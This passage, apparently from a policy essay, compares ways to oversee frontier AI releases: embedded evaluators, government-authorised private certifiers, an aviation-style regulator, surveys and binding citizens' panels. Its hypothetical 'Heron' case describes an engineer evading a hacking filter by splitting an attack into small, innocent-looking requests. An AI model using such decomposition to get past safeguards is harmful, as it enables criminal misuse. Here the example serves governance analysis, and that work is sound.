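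Funding from the developer is a more direct problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic is paying Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies also announced a partnership in December 2025 to bring Claude to large businesses, which looks like the kind of other business tie the letter's signatories wanted to rule out.

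No choice of evaluator would prevent a developer from ending the arrangement. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the bank. As Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, a bank supervisor can issue warnings, then orders, and ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. If METR thinks Anthropic is about to release a dangerous model, it can tell Anthropic and then the public, but it can only complain if Anthropic ends the arrangement.

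Evaluators help with publicity and with part of outside enforcement. They could also test whether a developer applies its access rules consistently by comparing samples of refused and approved applicants. The projects announced so far mostly cover how models behave and how well companies monitor them, so a developer would have to widen the evaluators' scope to include access decisions.

### Protection from lawsuits in exchange for inspection

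Dean Ball, who later criticised Fable's hidden limits, wanted a system that developers would have a financial reason to join. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government authorise and oversee private certifying bodies. Developers could choose to join one, and it would check that they met a heightened standard of care. In return, they would be protected from tort claims (civil suits for harm) over customers' misuse of their models.

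Suppose a criminal uses Heron to shut down a hospital, and the hospital sues Heron's developer for careless safeguards. Certification would give the developer a defence against this suit. The defence would not cover claims under civil rights or consumer protection law, because Ball limited it to torts.

Ball would authorise several certifiers because nobody yet knows which rules work best. They could compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. He would also have them examine whole companies, including research practices and models that only staff use, because procedures built around a launch can miss internal deployment. A certifier could also pass safety information between developers, who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

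But competition could favour the most lenient certifier. Suppose one certifier requires safeguards that would cost Heron's developer $30 million a year, and another accepts safeguards that would cost $10 million. If both offer the same protection from suits over misuse, the developer saves $20 million a year by choosing the second. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

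Ball acknowledged this danger and included safeguards against it. The most obvious remedy is for government to withdraw a lax certifier's authorisation, which would also remove the protection of every developer that certifier had approved. Developers would then have a reason to avoid certifiers with poor reputations. But officials would still have to notice the laxity, ideally before it contributed to a disaster, so government would need much of the expertise that the system was supposed to draw from outside it.

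The bargain also depends on how much developers fear being sued. If courts rarely hold them responsible for customers' crimes, the protection is worth little to developers and few will join. If courts often do, the hospital gives up a valuable claim. The hospital might still be better off if certification made attacks much rarer, but under a lenient certifier it would face the same danger and have nobody to sue. A legislature could reduce this problem by making certified developers pay into a compensation fund.

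Ball's system would give safety decisions a stronger mandate, because a legislature would have authorised the certifiers, and it would add outside enforcement. It could improve publicity if certifiers had to publish their standards. It would do less for people who were denied access by a developer. The water utility would benefit only if a certifier's standard also covered how developers treat applicants, and Ball designed the system mainly to prevent harm from AI, not to share access to it.

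### A public regulator that can block a release

In June, Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of AI models for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models. The Decoder reported that he suggested basing the agency on the Federal Aviation Administration, which approves aircraft before airlines can fly them.

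The FAA also shows the danger of relying on companies to check themselves. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that it let Boeing check much of its own work on the 737 MAX, and that two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. A regulator of AI would face stronger pressure to rely on the companies, because they have most of the experts and computers needed to test a frontier model. It could hire from the companies, but its staff might then go easy on old colleagues or future employers. Long bans on returning to the companies would help, but they would make hiring harder.

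The power to block a release also depends on who has to prove what. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), Politico published a confidential bill on 16 October that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

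An aircraft maker has to show that its plane is safe before it can carry passengers. Anthropic's draft instead put the burden of proof on the government. Suppose experts think there is a one in ten chance that Heron would let criminals disable hospitals nationwide. Under an aviation-style rule, Heron would stay off the market until its developer had dealt with that doubt. Under the draft, a judge could agree with the experts and still find that a one in ten chance was not an imminent catastrophe.

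A good argument for involving a court is that a judge could have demanded the specific reasons that the June directive left out. But a legislature can provide that protection without requiring such a high standard of evidence. It could let an agency block a release immediately on reasonable evidence, require published reasons, and give the developer a quick hearing where officials must defend the decision.

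Amodei has since asked for more than the tests he described in June. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. A company that asks for regulation may be sincere and still prefer rules that suit it. Anthropic, for instance, can bear any fixed cost of compliance more easily than a start-up can.

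Critics also worry that a regulator would be too slow. At the current pace of AI development, a six-month review would often end after the model was out of date. A deadline would help, but the legislature would have to decide what happened if the agency missed it. Automatic approval would reward developers for overwhelming the agency with paperwork, while automatic refusal would penalize them for the agency's lack of staff. A short extension that a senior official had to justify in public would largely avoid both problems.

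A national regulator would also leave out most of the people affected, who live in other countries. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) reports on an October letter whose signatories wanted an international regulator and wanted AI breaches made public. An international body could give a hospital in Nairobi some voice through its government, but governments would have to agree to create it, and the United States and China would have to let it inspect their companies.

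A regulator whose powers came from a published law would do more for mandate and outside enforcement than any of the other proposals. The law could also require reasons and appeals. The events of June showed that officials can have great power over a release and still do badly on publicity and consistency.

### Asking the public, or letting it decide

Amodei wrote in September that society "must have a say" in how AI is used. A company can ask for the public's opinion without giving the public any power. The Anthropic Public Record, for example, surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of less than half a percentage point, but even a perfect measurement of opinion would leave the company free to do the opposite of what the public wants. Microsoft held a similar consultation when it opened a draft code of conduct for its models to six weeks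 of public comment, as Rosenbacke and colleagues describe.

Surveys can still be useful. If most people wanted hospitals to get new security tools before banks, a developer that put banks first would need to justify that choice. But the company normally chooses the questions, and people often answer without having thought about the trade-offs. "Should AI be safe?" and "Should small firms wait six months for tools that large firms already have?" are about the same policy, but answers to the first might suggest support for it and answers to the second opposition.

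For a process to be binding, someone must decide in advance what effect its result will have. In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia chose 160 citizens largely at random, gave them most of a year to study voting systems, and put their recommendation to a referendum. The result would bind the government if at least 60% of voters agreed, a threshold made public before the vote. In 2005, 57.7% did, so the province kept its old system. France's convention on climate policy, by contrast, relied on a promise from President Emmanuel Macron to pass on its proposals "without filter", and the government later weakened or dropped many of them.

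A legislature could have a citizens' panel set priorities for access to AI, which a regulator would then apply. A developer could also sign a contract binding it to a panel's decision on a stated question. The contract would be easier to set up than the legislation but also easier to abandon, as with Facebook's user votes.

A panel of ordinary people could help decide some questions about access without understanding all of AI, although the usual objection is that they don't understand it. The panel could judge who should come first for scarce places in a trusted access programme, a question on which engineers have no special expertise. It should not be asked whether a filter will resist attackers, because it could not judge that. Courts already ask jurors to decide difficult cases after experts have explained the evidence.

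The experts could still steer the panel, so someone other than the developer should choose them. It also matters which public is asked, since an American panel would give a nurse in Copenhagen no more say than before.

Of the proposals, a binding panel would do the most to show that fair-minded people, including some who lose out, accept the reasons behind a priority. It would also strengthen the mandate, but it would do little for consistency or appeals because someone else would have to apply its decision to each applicant.

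### Heron, two weeks before launch

Suppose Heron's developer plans to open the model to the public on 1 March, with a filter on hacking requests. On 15 February an engineer gets past the filter in 12 of 40 attempts by splitting an attack into small, innocent-looking requests. Her manager doubts that criminals would go to the trouble. A rival has just launched a similar model, and the chief executive wants to keep the date. A better filter would take six weeks, during which small firms outside the trusted access programme would have no access to Heron.

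If the developer keeps decision records, the chief executive has to answer the engineer's objection in writing and sign the answer before the launch. He may decide to delay the launch instead. If he signs, the launch goes ahead unless the supervisor already has the power to stop it.

Evaluators inside the company could repeat the 40 attempts and warn the board, but only if they found out about the problem. Under terms like Apollo's, they would have to involve the company before any substantive talk with the engineer, unless it had already approved her. As Mowshowitz recounts, they also could not publish what she told them unless the company formally confirmed it or they established it independently. They could do the latter by rerunning the test, provided the filter was within their scope. Even so, their report might not appear until after 1 March, when it could only embarrass the company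 into fixing the filter.

If a certifier's standard covered attacks split into small requests, the developer might lose its protection from lawsuits by launching, and could prefer to delay for six weeks. But if the certifier visited once a year and had last come in November, it would not affect the decision.

A regulator with authority like the FAA's could refuse approval until the developer fixed the filter. Under Anthropic's October draft, officials would have to go to court with 12 successes out of 40 as their evidence, and they would probably lose. A citizens' panel could not learn the subject and reach a decision in two weeks. It could affect the launch only if it had already made a binding decision about how long small firms should wait while a developer closes a known gap.

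The engineer might also be wrong about the danger. If her method produced only attacks that older public models could already produce, a six-week delay would protect almost nobody and would leave the small firms worse off. So whoever stopped the launch should have to give reasons too. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a right to a fast appeal when a supervisor orders a stop, and a record of the supervisor's decisions not to act. A regulator would need similar checks.

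### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Who checks | What they see | What they can do if they disagree | Who pays | Tests it would help meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision records and review times | The public at first, later a supervisor | Summaries for the public, full records for the supervisor | Criticise at first; later stop actions on a published list | The developer for records; a pooled fund for the supervisor | Publicity, relevant reasons, consistency; outside enforcement once there is a stop |
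| Evaluators inside companies | Groups such as METR and Apollo Research | Internal models, data and staff, within agreed limits | Warn the company and publish, subject to redactions | Donors or the developer; pooled funds would be better | Publicity, part of outside enforcement |
| Ball's certifiers | Private bodies that government authorises | The company's models and practices, as the standard requires | Refuse certification, which removes protection from some lawsuits | Probably developers, through fees | Mandate, outside enforcement; publicity if standards are public |
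| Public regulator | A government agency, perhaps with outside testers | Whatever the law lets it demand | Block or withdraw a model, directly or through a court | Taxpayers, or a levy on developers | Mandate, outside enforcement; publicity and appeal if the law requires them |
| Public survey | Nobody, since respondents only give opinions | The questions and any background the organiser supplies | Nothing | Usually the company | Some help with relevant reasons |
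| Binding citizens' panel | Citizens chosen by lot | Evidence from experts on a stated question | Set a priority that the developer or regulator must follow | Preferably public funds | Mandate, relevant reasons |
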